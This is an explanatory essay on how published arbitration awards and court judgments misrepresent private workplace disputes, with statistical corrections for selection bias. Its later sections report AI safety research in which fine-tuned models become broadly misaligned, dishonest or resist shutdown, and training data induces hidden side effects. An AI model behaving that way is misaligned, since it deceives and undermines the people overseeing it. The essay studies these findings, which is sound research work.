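The closest thing to a direct comparison of public and private decisions about workplace conduct is a study of unionised American workplaces, *How Representative Are Published Decisions* (Stieber, Block and Corbitt, 1984). It covers 1,213 awards in which an arbitrator decided whether an employer had good reason to dismiss someone. Two commercial publishers, the Bureau of National Affairs (BNA) and Commerce Clearing House (CCH), printed 759 of them between 1979 and 1981. The other 454 were unpublished awards from Michigan, which the researchers obtained from the two agencies that supply lists of arbitrators.

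The table gives the percentage of awards in which the arbitrator upheld the dismissal, meaning the employer won. It includes three of the fifteen specific reasons for dismissal studied.

| | All dismissals | Poor performance | Falsified records | Excessive absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished | 44.4 | 39.5 | 44.0 | 57.9 |
| BNA | 50.9 | 84.4 | 71.4 | 56.7 |
| CCH | 30.5 | 25.0 | 27.3 | 50.0 |
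| Both publishers pooled | 43.0 | 55.9 | 52.2 | 53.5 |

In the first column, employers won 43.0% of the pooled published cases and 44.4% of the unpublished ones. These figures are close only because two errors nearly cancelled out. BNA's figure was about 6 points too high and CCH's about 14 points too low, but there were more BNA awards than CCH awards, in roughly the proportion needed to offset the difference. If nine-tenths of the published awards had come from BNA, employers would have won about 49% of them, compared with about 33% if nine-tenths had come from CCH.

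The cancellation also fails within types of case. Employers won 84% of the poor-performance cases that BNA printed and 25% of those that CCH printed. These rates are rough because each rests on only about 30 to 40 awards, but a model trained on one publisher's volumes could learn nearly the opposite pattern from a model trained on the other's. Combining both publishers' cases in the training data would give a rate of 56%, compared with under 40% in the unpublished cases. A developer who checked only the win rate across all types of case would miss this discrepancy.

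Representatives of the two publishers said they looked for clear reasoning, unusual issues and cases likely to interest practitioners. Neither publisher admitted to choosing awards by who won. The mix of topics fits their account. Excessive absence, the most common specific reason for dismissal, accounted for 17.5% of the unpublished cases and 6.2% of the published ones, while a miscellaneous group of rarer reasons accounted for 18% of the unpublished cases and 32% of the published ones. Women brought 28% of the unpublished grievances and 15% of the published ones, partly because the unpublished awards included many more from the public sector.

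None of this explains why the publishers' win rates differed so much. Stieber and colleagues found no significant difference between public and private employers, or between the two agencies. Each publisher's bias remained in a regression that controlled for the worker's sex and occupation, the sector, the use of lawyers and the most frequent arbitrators.

They also found no significant difference in win rates between awards the parties had released for publication and awards they had not. This matters because a losing party might refuse to release an embarrassing award. In this sample, the distortion seems to have come from the editors' choice of which awards to publish. Earl Curry, an arbitrator and law professor who commented on the study, thought it revealed more about the editors' "bias and predilections" than about anything else. The need for consent still kept most awards from reaching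 the editors. Curry (1984) got both sides to agree to publication in fewer than 5% of cases.

The main weakness of the study is that the published awards came from across the country, while the unpublished ones came only from Michigan and partly from a different year. Stieber and colleagues doubted that this mattered much for dismissals, but they couldn't rule it out. Regional differences might explain some of the gap between either publisher's awards and the unpublished ones, but they could not easily explain the 20-point gap between BNA and CCH, since both drew on national material.

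### How much law there is in an award

Published awards may also give the wrong idea of how arbitrators reason. Levinson, O'Hara O'Connor and Skiba (2020) examined 602 labour awards from American federal court cases filed over about a decade from 2000. These included awards nobody had chosen to publish, some of them handwritten by joint boards of union and company representatives.

*Is Labor Arbitration Lawless?* (2021), by the same team, reports that only 99 of the awards, or 16%, cited a statute, a court decision or a government agency's rule. In 17 of those, the arbitrator cited a statute and followed it. The remaining 503 awards cited none of these sources, though some referred to a textbook or other secondary source.

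Earlier researchers had found many more citations to law because they had mostly read published awards. Perry Zirkel examined 100 awards printed by BNA and found that two-thirds cited external authority. Mark Weidenmaier looked at 208 newer ones, and roughly a quarter cited a court opinion, about twice the 13% of awards in the court filings that did.

Subject matter explains part of the gap. About 66% of Weidenmaier's awards concerned discipline or dismissal, compared with 35% of those in the court filings, and arbitrators cite outside law more often in such cases. Some of the older studies looked only at discrimination claims, where a statute is obvious to cite. Levinson and colleagues didn't compare published and unpublished awards of the same type, so they can't say how much of the gap is due to publication.

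The study's sample is also selective. Most of the awards were in court because somebody was unhappy with the result, although in 43% of cases nobody had challenged the award. An award that both sides obeyed without going to court would usually not appear in the court's records.

An arbitrator who cites no law may still explain a decision carefully. Most labour grievances depend on the wording of a union contract, past practice in the plant, or whether a punishment fitted the offence, and may not involve a statute at all. The omission is more worrying when a statute is relevant. No award on a contract's ban on discrimination cited law outside the contract, even though federal statutes also cover discrimination. Awards were more likely to cite law when at least one side had a lawyer, or when an established agency had supplied the arbitrator.

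A model trained on BNA's volumes would probably learn to write awards with more legal citations than arbitrators typically use. That would be a fault in a model meant to describe arbitration accurately, but a worker with a discrimination claim might be better served by an arbitrator who looked up the law.

### From court files to HR files

The Chicago study compares only court cases, so even its unpublished cases involved someone who had filed a federal lawsuit. Its settlements all ended lawsuits, so they aren't direct evidence about deals made before anyone sued. The labour studies are closer to the workplace, but their disputes had already passed through a grievance procedure with a union involved and gone to an outside decision-maker. None of these researchers examined employers' own grievance files, so applying their results to early settlements and internal HR rulings is an inference,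 and it is safer for some features than for others.

Private disputes are probably simpler than published ones. In Chicago, the suits without opinions had thinner files, fewer plaintiffs and smaller demands, and the labour publishers left out routine absence cases. The Acas figures for Britain suggest the same pattern at an earlier stage, since simple pay disputes were less likely to become tribunal claims than complaints of discrimination or whistleblowing. Grievances that never go beyond the employer are likely to be even more ordinary.

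The style of reasoning probably changes in the same direction. If most labour arbitrators don't cite a statute, an HR manager writing a decision letter is unlikely to cite many. In the Leeds case, the employer will probably discuss the promotion criteria, the supervisor's scores and what the witnesses said. A model trained mainly on judgments might draft something closer to a legal opinion and say too little about the scores.

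Who wins is much harder to infer. Even among published labour awards, the direction of the error depended on the publisher, and in Chicago it depended on whether settlements counted as successes. Internal rulings also differ in a way that none of these comparisons can measure, because the employer is judging a complaint against itself or one of its managers. It might reject more complaints than a tribunal would, out of loyalty or fear of setting a precedent, or it might uphold more, because it can fix a small mistake cheaply before anyone hires a lawyer. We can't tell which effect is larger from the win rates in court opinions and published awards.

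## Can statistics correct for the missing cases?

Statisticians have several ways to estimate a whole population from an unrepresentative sample. All of them need information that the published cases don't contain, such as how often each kind of dispute becomes public.

### What a model learns from published cases

Let X stand for the facts of a dispute as a model receives them and Y for the outcome. Let S = 1 if the public can read the case and S = 0 if not. The supervisor in Leeds would like to know P(Y | X), the probability of each outcome across all disputes with facts like hers. A model trained to predict outcomes from published cases learns P(Y | X, S = 1), the same probability among published cases only. Bayes' rule connects the two:

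P(Y | X, S = 1) = P(Y | X) × P(S = 1 | X, Y) / P(S = 1 | X)

The top of the fraction is the chance that a case with these facts and this outcome becomes public. The bottom is the chance that a case with these facts becomes public, whatever its outcome. If the two are equal for every outcome, the model learns the right probabilities. They are equal only when, among cases with the same facts, the outcome doesn't affect whether a case becomes public.

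Publication can depend heavily on the facts of a case without distorting the win rate for each type of case. Suppose a tribunal published every disability case but only one in ten wage cases, chosen at random. The training data would contain far too many disability cases, but the share of wins within each type would be right. If the published wage cases were instead mostly ones that workers lost, a model would learn that wage claims usually fail.

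Settlement probably causes the harmful kind of selection, because X includes only what somebody wrote down. An employer may settle because of an email that the worker's complaint doesn't mention. Two complaints can then look identical to a model, even though the one with the damaging email behind it is more likely to succeed and less likely to reach a published judgment.

*Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) proved that when publication depends on the outcome in this way, no method can recover P(Y | X) from the published cases alone without adding assumptions. Part of the proof uses two imaginary worlds with identical published data. With illustrative numbers, workers in one world win half of all disputes, but 10% of wins and 40% of losses become public. In the other, workers win only 20% of disputes, and wins and losses are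 equally likely to become public. Workers win 20% of the published cases in both worlds, so even a million published cases would not help a researcher tell which world she was in.

A general chatbot learns from more than case outcomes. For example, it may have read that most claims settle, and it could take that into account. But this would be outside information about the missing cases, which the theorem requires.

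### A thousand complaints

Suppose that workers make 1,000 complaints, of which 400 are well founded (all the numbers here are invented). Employers tend to settle the well-founded ones quietly and fight the rest, so the well-founded ones are less likely to end in a published decision.

| | Well founded | Not well founded | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Chance of a published decision | 10% | 40% | 28% |
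| Published | 40 | 240 | 280 |
| Unpublished | 360 | 360 | 720 |

Only 40 of the 280 published complaints (14%) are well founded, compared with 40% of all complaints. The formula gives the same answer: 0.40 × 0.10 / 0.28 ≈ 0.14.

Someone who knew the two publication rates could correct the error by *reweighting*, which means counting each published case for itself and for the similar cases that are missing. One well-founded complaint in ten became public, so each published one counts as 10. The publication rate for the others was 40%, so each of those counts as 1 / 0.40 = 2.5. The totals are then 40 × 10 = 400 well-founded complaints and 240 × 2.5 = 600 others, which brings the well-founded share back to 40%.

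A developer could do much the same by repeating the 40 well-founded cases in the training data. The data would then contain the right proportion of well-founded complaints, but still only 40 different ones. Reweighting also fails for any type of case that never becomes public. If employers settled every complaint supported by a recording, there would be no published case of that type to count more heavily.

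Without the publication rates, an analyst can be certain only of a range for the share of complaints that were well founded. For example, the analyst might know only that 280 of 1,000 complaints were published and that 40 of those 280 were well founded. If none of the other 720 were well founded, the true share would be 40 in 1,000, or 4%. If all of them were, it would be 760 in 1,000, or 76%. The range is 72 percentage points wide because 72% of the cases are missing.

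Knowing roughly how the rates compare can narrow the range, even without the exact rates. If we knew that well-founded complaints were no more likely than others to become public, the published 14% would be a minimum, and the true share would lie between 14% and 76%. If we knew that other complaints were between two and six times as likely to become public as well-founded ones, the share would lie between 25% and 50%. This second range comes from converting the published share to odds of 40 to 240, or 1 to 6, and multiplying by two and by six, which gives odds of 1 to 3 and 1 to 1.

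Even a wide range of possible values can support a decision. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) studies how to judge an algorithm's accuracy and fairness when some outcomes are missing. It shows that, under certain measures of accuracy and fairness, one can sometimes prove that another algorithm would be more accurate for two groups of people and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

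Some comparisons also stay accurate despite the selection. Suppose that having a witness triples the odds that a complaint is well founded, and that publication depends only on whether the complaint is well founded, with well-founded complaints a quarter as likely to be published as unfounded ones. The odds among published complaints are then a quarter of the true odds, with or without a witness, so a witness still triples them. A model could correctly learn how much a witness raises the odds while greatly underestimating the odds for every complaint.

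Outside statistics can repair the rest if they cover the right thing. Suppose that 30% of workers with lawyers win and 10% of those without, and that in each group publication has nothing to do with who wins. If 80% of the workers in published cases had lawyers, the published win rate would be

0.80 × 30% + 0.20 × 10% = 26%.

If a complete count showed that only 30% of all workers had lawyers, the corrected rate would be

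0.30 × 30% + 0.70 × 10% = 16%.

Under a general result from Bareinboim and colleagues, statistics can correct for the missing cases when outside data cover whatever links a case's publication to its outcome. In Britain, though, the courts service has suspended one possible source of such data, its annual tables on who had a lawyer at the tribunal.

### Why close cases go to trial

Nobody publishes figures on how often good and bad complaints become public. A theory of why disputes settle might at least show which ones go missing. The most influential such theory is in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984).

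Imagine all disputes arranged along a line, with worse conduct by the employer further to the right. The legal standard is a point on the line. The worker would win any dispute to the right of it and lose any dispute to the left. Neither side knows exactly where its own dispute lies, so each makes an estimate, with some random error, and works out the worker's chance of winning. Call the worker's answer P_w and the employer's answer P_e. Let J be the sum at stake, and let K be the extra cost of a trial compared with settling, for both sides together. The parties go to trial if

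P_w − P_e > K / J.

The worker and the employer settle unless the worker is so much more optimistic than the employer about going to trial that no settlement would satisfy both.

This rule tends to send close cases to trial. Klerman and Lee explain why with an example in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025). Suppose the worker's estimate falls exactly on the legal standard, so she thinks she has a 50% chance of winning. If the employer's estimate is one standard deviation to the left, the employer will put her chance at 16%, which is 34 points lower. If both estimates were two standard deviations further left, she would put her chance at about 2% and the employer would put it at 0.1%. They would be only 2 points apart, even though they disagree about the facts as much as before. If a trial would cost an extra $20,000 and $100,000 is at stake, K / J is 0.20, so the first dispute goes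 to trial and the second settles.

As the parties get better at estimating, the disputes that go to trial fall closer to the legal standard. Very close to the standard, about as many disputes fall on one side as on the other, even if most disputes overall are weak. The win rate at trial therefore approaches 50% under any legal standard. This result holds only if both sides have the same amount at stake. If the employer also fears that losing would encourage other workers to sue, it has more to lose than the worker has to gain, and workers should win fewer than half of the trials.

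Priest and Klein supported this with graphs and simulations. Lee and Klerman published the first rigorous proof 32 years later, in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses* (2016), confirming that the win rate approaches 50% as the errors approach zero. However, a looser version of the claim, that settlement always leaves a win rate closer to 50% than if every dispute had gone to trial, is true only for some distributions of disputes.

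Priest and Klein concluded that if selection is this strong, the win rate at trial provides no information about whether the law favours workers or whether most complaints have merit. A model trained on trial verdicts would learn that workers have roughly even chances, which would be true only of cases that went to trial.

### What win rates can still show

Priest and Klein overestimated how many cases settle. They knew that about 1% of American cases went to trial and inferred that the other 99% settled, but judges end many cases by ruling on motions. According to Klerman and Lee, a better estimate is about two-thirds, and in other countries the settlement rate is often 20% or lower. If so many disputes fail to settle, the parties' estimates can't be very accurate, and real disputes are far from the 50% limit.

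Selection would then be only partial, so win rates can still support valid conclusions about the law, as Klerman and Lee (2014) argued in *Inferences from Litigated Cases*. The only direct test they later found supports their argument. Siegelman and Donohue expected discrimination suits to be weaker in recessions, because sacked workers struggle to find new jobs and so have more reason to sue. The win rate at trial fell, whereas it would not have changed if selection were total.

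Other economists dropped the assumption that the two sides are equally well informed. The employer in Leeds has the promotion scores and the interview notes, and the supervisor may have neither. In a standard model, the worker makes one take-it-or-leave-it demand, which the employer accepts if it knows it is in the wrong and refuses if it has a good defence. Workers then win a smaller share of trials than they would if every dispute were tried, and the win rate does not tend towards 50%. Steven Shavell used a model of this type to show that any win rate at trial is possible.

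In *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate* (2013, last revised 2016), Gelbach argues that Klerman and Lee are too optimistic. He shows that a change in the law that helps workers can lower their win rate at trial. In a version of his example with invented numbers, every worker claims $100,000, and a trial would cost each side $10,000. A third of the workers have a 20% chance of winning, a third have a 50% chance and a third have an 80% chance. Only the employers know each worker's chance. The workers do best by demanding $90,000, which only the employers facing an 80% chance of losing will accept. The other disputes go to trial, and workers win 35% of them.

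Now suppose the law changes so that three-quarters of the weakest claims rise from a 20% chance to a 50% chance. The middle group is now so large that workers do better by demanding $60,000, which employers in that group will also accept. Only the claims that still have a 20% chance go to trial. The win rate at trial falls from 35% to 20%, even though no claim has become harder to win and a quarter of all claims have become easier.

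Klerman and Lee's conditions rule out such cases, but Gelbach argues that they are hard to check. One of them holds for the normal distribution but not for another common distribution whose graph looks almost identical. His objection is a good reason not to use win rates alone to tell which way the law has moved, but it doesn't support the earlier claim that selection removes all the information in them.

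Direct evidence on settled cases is rare because it requires access to their files. David Studdert and Michelle Mello had experts review insurers' files on American medical malpractice claims, both settled and litigated. Klerman and Lee report that 10% of the claims involving a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of those without one, a ratio of 2.3. Using that ratio in the invented example, instead of the true ratio of four, would raise the estimated share of well-founded complaints from 14% to about 28%, still well short of the true 40%. There is also no particular reason to expect the ratio for hospitals to apply to HR departments.

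Klerman found an older natural experiment in thirteenth-century private prosecutions. For a time, judges took jury verdicts even in cases the parties had settled. The proportions found guilty in the settled and litigated cases were far apart, at 82% and 37%. (Klerman and Lee attach the higher figure to the litigated cases, but they also describe the prosecutors' win rate at trial as low, so it is hard to be sure which way the difference went.)

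*Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Helland, Klerman and Lee, 2018) provides the main evidence against strong selection. It uses confidential closing statements from New York City cases in which the lawyer's fee depended on the result. The average settlement was very close to the average amount plaintiffs won at trial, counting losses as zero. High-value cases seem to have been no more likely to settle than low-value ones. Leandra Lederman, by contrast, found that tax disputes over larger sums were more likely to go to trial.

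Plaintiffs in Siegelman and Donohue's national sample of employment disputes won far less than half the time. Employers might win so often because they have more at stake, because they know more about their own conduct, or because many of the claims are weak. Each explanation implies something different about the settled cases, and the win rate alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

### The selective labels problem

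Machine-learning researchers had the same problem when they tried to compare algorithms with bail judges. An algorithm might predict whether a defendant will return for trial, but researchers can check the prediction only if a judge released the defendant. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) named the problem. A *label* is the correct answer attached to a training example, and the labels are selective because someone's earlier decision determined which ones exist. Medicine has an older version, called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong when only some patients, chosen by their doctors, get the definitive examination.

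Selective labels distort testing as well as training. According to D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the core of the problem is that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision system it is meant to improve. Developers usually test a model on cases they kept out of its training, but if those cases also come from published decisions, they have the same gap. In the invented example, a model that gave every complaint a 14% chance of being well founded would look perfectly calibrated on any number of new published cases.

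A missing label can be hidden or nonexistent, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out. Whether a manager made an offensive remark is a fact, even if no outsider learns it. Someone with access to the closed file might work it out, much as Studdert and Mello's experts judged whether a doctor had made a mistake. But a settled dispute has no verdict, so any label for how the tribunal would have ruled has to be somebody's prediction, and a model trained on such labels will copy the predictor's mistakes.

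Bail research also provides one of the better solutions. In New York City, defendants are assigned to judges almost at random, and some judges release many more people than others. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) uses these differences to estimate the misconduct rate for all defendants. It measures how the rate among released defendants changes from stricter to more lenient judges, then extends the trend to a hypothetical judge who releases nearly everyone. Because assignment is almost random, that judge's rate would be close to the rate for all defendants. The paper estimates that an algorithm corrected in this way, and adjusted to remove racial disparities, had a mean squared error 12.1% lower than a conventional one.

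A similar method could work for court decisions if cases were assigned to judges at random and some judges published more of their decisions than others. Suppose well-founded complaints make up 19% of the published cases of a judge who publishes 30% of her decisions, 28% for a judge who publishes 60%, and 37% for a judge who publishes 90%. The share of well-founded complaints rises by 3 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the publication rate, so it should be 40% for a judge who published everything.

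The estimate is fairly safe because the last judge publishes 90% of her rulings. Her cases alone put the true share between 33% and 43%, whatever the missing 10% contain. If the most open judge published only 30%, we would have to extend the trend over the other 70% with no data to check it. Private disputes are closer to that situation, because there may be no employer that publishes 90% of its rulings. Employers also don't receive grievances at random.

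### Heckman's correction

The economist James Heckman published the best-known correction for selection in 1979. It doesn't require known publication rates, but it makes up for that with assumptions. It works most simply for an amount of money, so let Y now be the damages in a case. The method uses two equations:

Y = βX + u

S = 1 if γX + δZ + v > 0

In the first equation, β is the effect of the recorded facts on damages, and u stands for everything relevant that nobody recorded. The second equation describes which cases become public, where Z is an extra variable and v stands for unrecorded influences on publication. If u and v are related, for instance because an outrageous detail both raises damages and makes an editor more likely to publish the case, then the published cases will give the wrong β.

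Heckman's procedure has two steps. The researcher first uses all cases, published and unpublished, to estimate how the chance of publication depends on X and Z. From this she calculates a number λ for each published case, which is larger the less likely the case was to become public. She then includes λ when she estimates the effect of the facts on damages:

E(Y | X, Z, S = 1) = βX + ρσλ

Here ρ is the correlation between u and v, and σ is the typical size of u. A dull-looking case that became public anyway probably had something unusual about it that nobody recorded. If unusual cases also tend to bring higher damages, ρ is positive, and the last term removes the excess from the estimate of β.

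The extra variable Z has to affect whether a case is published without otherwise affecting damages. Without such a variable, λ depends only on the facts already in X, and the procedure can separate the effect of the facts from the effect of selection only by assuming that u and v follow a normal distribution. Even a small error in that assumption may make the estimate badly wrong.

A sudden change in one court's publishing policy would be a better choice for Z than differences in publishing habits between courts, provided that the disputes themselves stayed much the same. In Siegelman and Donohue's samples, discrimination suits produced opinions far more often in New York than in Dallas. If similar suits in the two cities differed only in their chance of publication, comparing them would show what publication does to the sample. But wages, employers and juries also differ between the cities,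 and could all affect damages.

The method also needs some data on the unpublished cases, at least X and Z. Hylton and Kim (2023), in *Trial Selection and Estimating Damages Equations*, note that researchers rarely have data on settled cases outside a few areas such as medical malpractice, where insurers keep records. They propose a way to work from published appeal decisions alone. They assume that a case reaches an appeal decision only if the damages exceed a threshold, equal to the two sides' combined legal costs divided by the gap between their estimates of the plaintiff's chances. Since nobody recorded the costs or the estimates, Hylton and Kim use details from the opinions as proxies, such as the number of lawyers and the number of pages.

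One test of such a correction used 136 appeals over deaths in Louisiana between 1901 and 1950. An ordinary regression showed that courts awarded the families of white victims about $4,006 more than the families of Black victims, after allowing for the victim's wage, occupation and other factors. Correcting for the missing cases raised the gap to $6,152. If the correction is right, the published opinions understate the racial gap in awards by about a third, and a model trained on them would underestimate the discrimination.

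The result depends on untested assumptions. A claim for a large sum may attract more lawyers and a longer opinion, so these details may not cleanly measure the threshold. The corrected estimate is also less precise, with a standard error of $1,185 compared with $739. Hylton and Kim call the exercise largely a proof of concept, which seems fair. It shows that selection could distort the estimate substantially, but without the settled cases nobody can check whether $6,152 is closer to the truth than $4,006.

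### Why a settlement sum is not a verdict

Even a large collection of settlement sums would not solve the problem, because each sum depends on what a trial would cost and how well each side bargains, as well as on the strength of the claim.

Suppose a worker in Ohio has a 40% chance of winning $100,000 at trial. The trial would cost her $15,000 and the employer $25,000, and each side pays its own costs. Both sides know all this and care only about the average result. On average, a trial would bring her

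0.40 × $100,000 − $15,000 = $25,000,

and it would cost the employer

0.40 × $100,000 + $25,000 = $65,000.

Any settlement between $25,000 and $65,000 is better for both of them than a trial. Where they settle in that range depends on their bargaining power. The same claim may settle for $27,000 if she has rent to pay and no savings, or for $62,000 if the employer is about to be sold and wants no bad publicity.

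Economists often assume that the parties split the difference, as Hylton and Kim do in one of their models. That would give $45,000 here. But an AI model has to infer the strength of the claim from the settlement sum. With the same stakes and costs, $45,000 would be acceptable to both sides if the worker's chance of winning were anywhere from 20% to 60%. Real settlements would usually be harder to interpret, because the agreement would not normally list either side's expected legal costs.

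Across many settlements, the effects of bargaining may partly cancel out. Helland and colleagues' New York data suggest that settlements can be close on average to what trials are worth, so a model trained on many of them might learn to estimate the value of a claim fairly well. But it still couldn't distinguish a claim with a 40% chance of winning $100,000 from one with an 80% chance of winning $50,000, because both are worth $40,000. A tribunal would probably reject the first claim and uphold the second.

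## Can a gap in training data change what a model values?

A model trained on few settlements may lack facts about how often employers settle or what workers accept, and supplying those facts would fix the problem. The gap could also cause *value misgeneralization*, a harder problem to fix, in which a model applies a standard that fitted its training cases to situations where that standard is wrong. For instance, it might learn from published cases that the side with the better legal claim should get its way, then apply that standard to disputes that call for a different one. "Value" here means only the standard that a model's answers follow, whether or not the model cares about anything.

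### Ignorance or the wrong standard?

Either fault can produce the same bad answer. Suppose the supervisor in Leeds asks a chatbot about her promotion grievance, and it advises her to prepare for a tribunal and refuse any offer that doesn't admit fault. The chatbot may have no information about how such disputes usually end, or it may put being proved right above everything else she could want.

A simple test is to supply the missing facts and ask again. The tester could tell the model that most disputes notified to Acas never become tribunal claims, that the supervisor wants to keep her job, and that the company would probably rescore the promotion if nobody had to admit wrongdoing. If the advice changes, the model lacked information, but if it stays the same, the model is probably applying the wrong standard.

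The test needs controls. A compliant model might take a passage about settlements as a hint that the tester wants to hear about them, and change its advice for that reason alone. Adding an equally long passage with no bearing on the choice would show how easily the advice changes. If the advice stays the same, the model may have ignored the new facts. The tester can check by asking it to predict which offers each side would accept. If it predicts well and still tells her to refuse them all, ignorance is no longer a good explanation.

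Even then, someone has to decide whether the standard is wrong, and an employment judge and a conciliator might disagree. The test also can't show where the standard came from. To find that out, researchers have to change the training text and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Goal misgeneralization

The idea comes from research on *goal misgeneralization*, much of it with agents in simple games. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that received correct feedback throughout training but still pursued the wrong goal in new situations. These agents are basic by today's standards, but one of them learned the wrong goal because of a gap in its training.

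The agent moved around a grid, earning a point for each apple it collected and losing a point whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which earned nothing but destroyed any monster that ran into it. The best strategy was to collect shields while monsters remained and apples afterwards. The researchers trained one agent on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on games of 200 steps. After the agent had destroyed the monsters, it kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples.

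The scoring was never wrong, since no agent ever earned a point for a shield. But training on short games did little to separate "always prefer shields" from "prefer shields when there are monsters", because both led to much the same behaviour. Agents trained on games of 100 steps did meet a world without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200. In the same way, "find out who is right" and "find out who is right when the parties need a ruling" give the same answers on a collection of judgments, and only disputes that ended some other way could separate them.

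Shah and colleagues' definition also requires that the model be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new situation. One sign of this is that it does so after a little prompting. A tester could therefore tell the chatbot to look for an outcome that both sides can accept. If the advice is then good, the model had the ability but was using the wrong standard by default. If the advice is still bad, the model may just be poor at settling disputes.

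*Goal misspecification* is a different fault, in which the training objective itself is wrong (*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, 2025). The tribunal dataset that labels settled claims as losses is an example. A model that learned from those labels to treat settlement as defeat would have generalised correctly from a bad target. Developers can fix that by relabelling the cases, whereas misgeneralization can happen even if every label is right.

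### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI then tested the effects of training on bad advice in eight fields, including law, health and career development. They generated 6,000 questions per field, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer and gave them 44 unrelated prompts. Wrong advice in any of the fields made the model broadly misaligned, and correct advice did not. A copy trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways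 to make money.

Wang and colleagues traced much of the effect to patterns in the model's internal activity. One pattern was most active on passages in which morally dubious characters speak. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. They propose that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice makes it more likely to answer as the sort of character who would give such advice and to show that character's other habits.

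If that is right, a model fine-tuned on judgments might answer more like a judge, even when nobody has asked for a ruling. This is speculative, because the OpenAI experiment used deliberately wrong advice, while published judgments are mostly competent.

Betley and colleagues' later work on bird names is a closer parallel, since the text was harmless. They fine-tuned models on outdated bird names, and the models began answering as if they were living in the nineteenth century. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for more cases like this. The researchers looked for small datasets, of about 150 questions and answers each, that read like ordinary training material but changed a model's behaviour on another subject. The search produced 6,575 datasets that caused one of eight target behaviours, such as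 resisting shutdown or advising people to drive drunk. About 72% of the datasets had the same side effect on all five other models tested.

The researchers also asked machine-learning experts to read some of the datasets and pick out a behaviour that each would cause. The experts were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol, a current language model, was right 86% of the time. A developer who read a collection of tribunal judgments and saw nothing alarming would therefore have weak grounds for ruling out side effects. The study doesn't show how common such effects are, because the search kept only the datasets that worked. Many of the effects were modest, and some disappeared when the researchers trained a model on the same data again.

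The case closest to disputes comes from a commercial product, Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had trained in business skills and in dealing with hostile counterparts. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a review of the company's report on the next model, quotes Anthropic as saying it discovered that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic dropped the training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals in a simulated vending business. Practice at bargaining seems to have affected the model's honesty, which is a concern for anyone who wants to train models on real negotiations. The quoted passage doesn't give the size of the effect or separate the business training from the rest.

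### Choosing the pretraining documents

Most public proxies for private disputes enter a model's training in pretraining, where experiments are rare because each one requires training a model from scratch. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models, varying only the text about AI systems. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

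The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios in which an AI assistant had to choose between an acceptable and a harmful action. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful one. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first column but not those in the second.

| Pretraining text | Situations covered | Situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
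| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples did much more than removing the existing discussion. If disputes work the same way, the shortage of well-handled settlements could matter more than the surplus of lawsuits, and deleting judgments would be a poor remedy. But the invented documents and the test were both about how AI systems act. A judgment describes what a judge did, so a model would have to generalize further to apply it to its own conduct. The tests were also simple choices between two options, and the researchers did not repeat the runs because pretraining is expensive.

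Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, further trained an existing model on about 3,000 invented documents, mostly in the style of institutional reports. The documents presented animal welfare as something that competent organisations take into account, and linked such concern to being a good AI assistant, but never told the reader to care about animals. On a test of compassionate reasoning about animals, the model scored 77%, compared with 40% for a version trained on questions and answers with similar content. The first model was given about 27 times as much relevant text, so the comparison is uneven. Still, the result suggests that a model can pick up a value from text that applies a standard repeatedly without urging the reader to adopt it, as judgments do.

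### Four hypotheses about dispute data

None of these experiments varied the disputes that a model learned from, and there may not yet be one that did. The links from dispute data to values are therefore hypotheses.

A model that learned about fairness mainly from legal judgments might treat whatever is lawful as fair. In an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, a British tribunal judge asks whether a reasonable employer could have dismissed the worker, and may not simply substitute a personal view. The judge can find the dismissal fair in law and still think it harsh. An employer hearing an internal appeal is free to consider whether the dismissal was too harsh and give the worker another chance, but the model might tell the employer only that the dismissal was defensible. One could test for this by telling the model that the company can afford to keep the worker, that her team wants her back,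 and that the appeal panel may consider more than the law. If the model still discusses only what a tribunal would allow, it is probably using the wrong standard.

Courts also have to rule on complaints that nobody can prove. On most disputed facts, the worker has to show that her version is more likely than not. Suppose 100 workers each complain of an offensive remark, and on the evidence each complaint has a 40% chance of being true. A tribunal that applied this rule would reject all 100, although about 40 of the remarks were made. The rule is sensible for deciding who pays damages, but an employer shouldn't use it to decide whether anything needs attention. The employer could move someone to another team, or watch for a second complaint about the same manager, without finding anybody guilty. A model that had mostly seen such complaints end in dismissal might write to the worker as though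 the remark had never been made.

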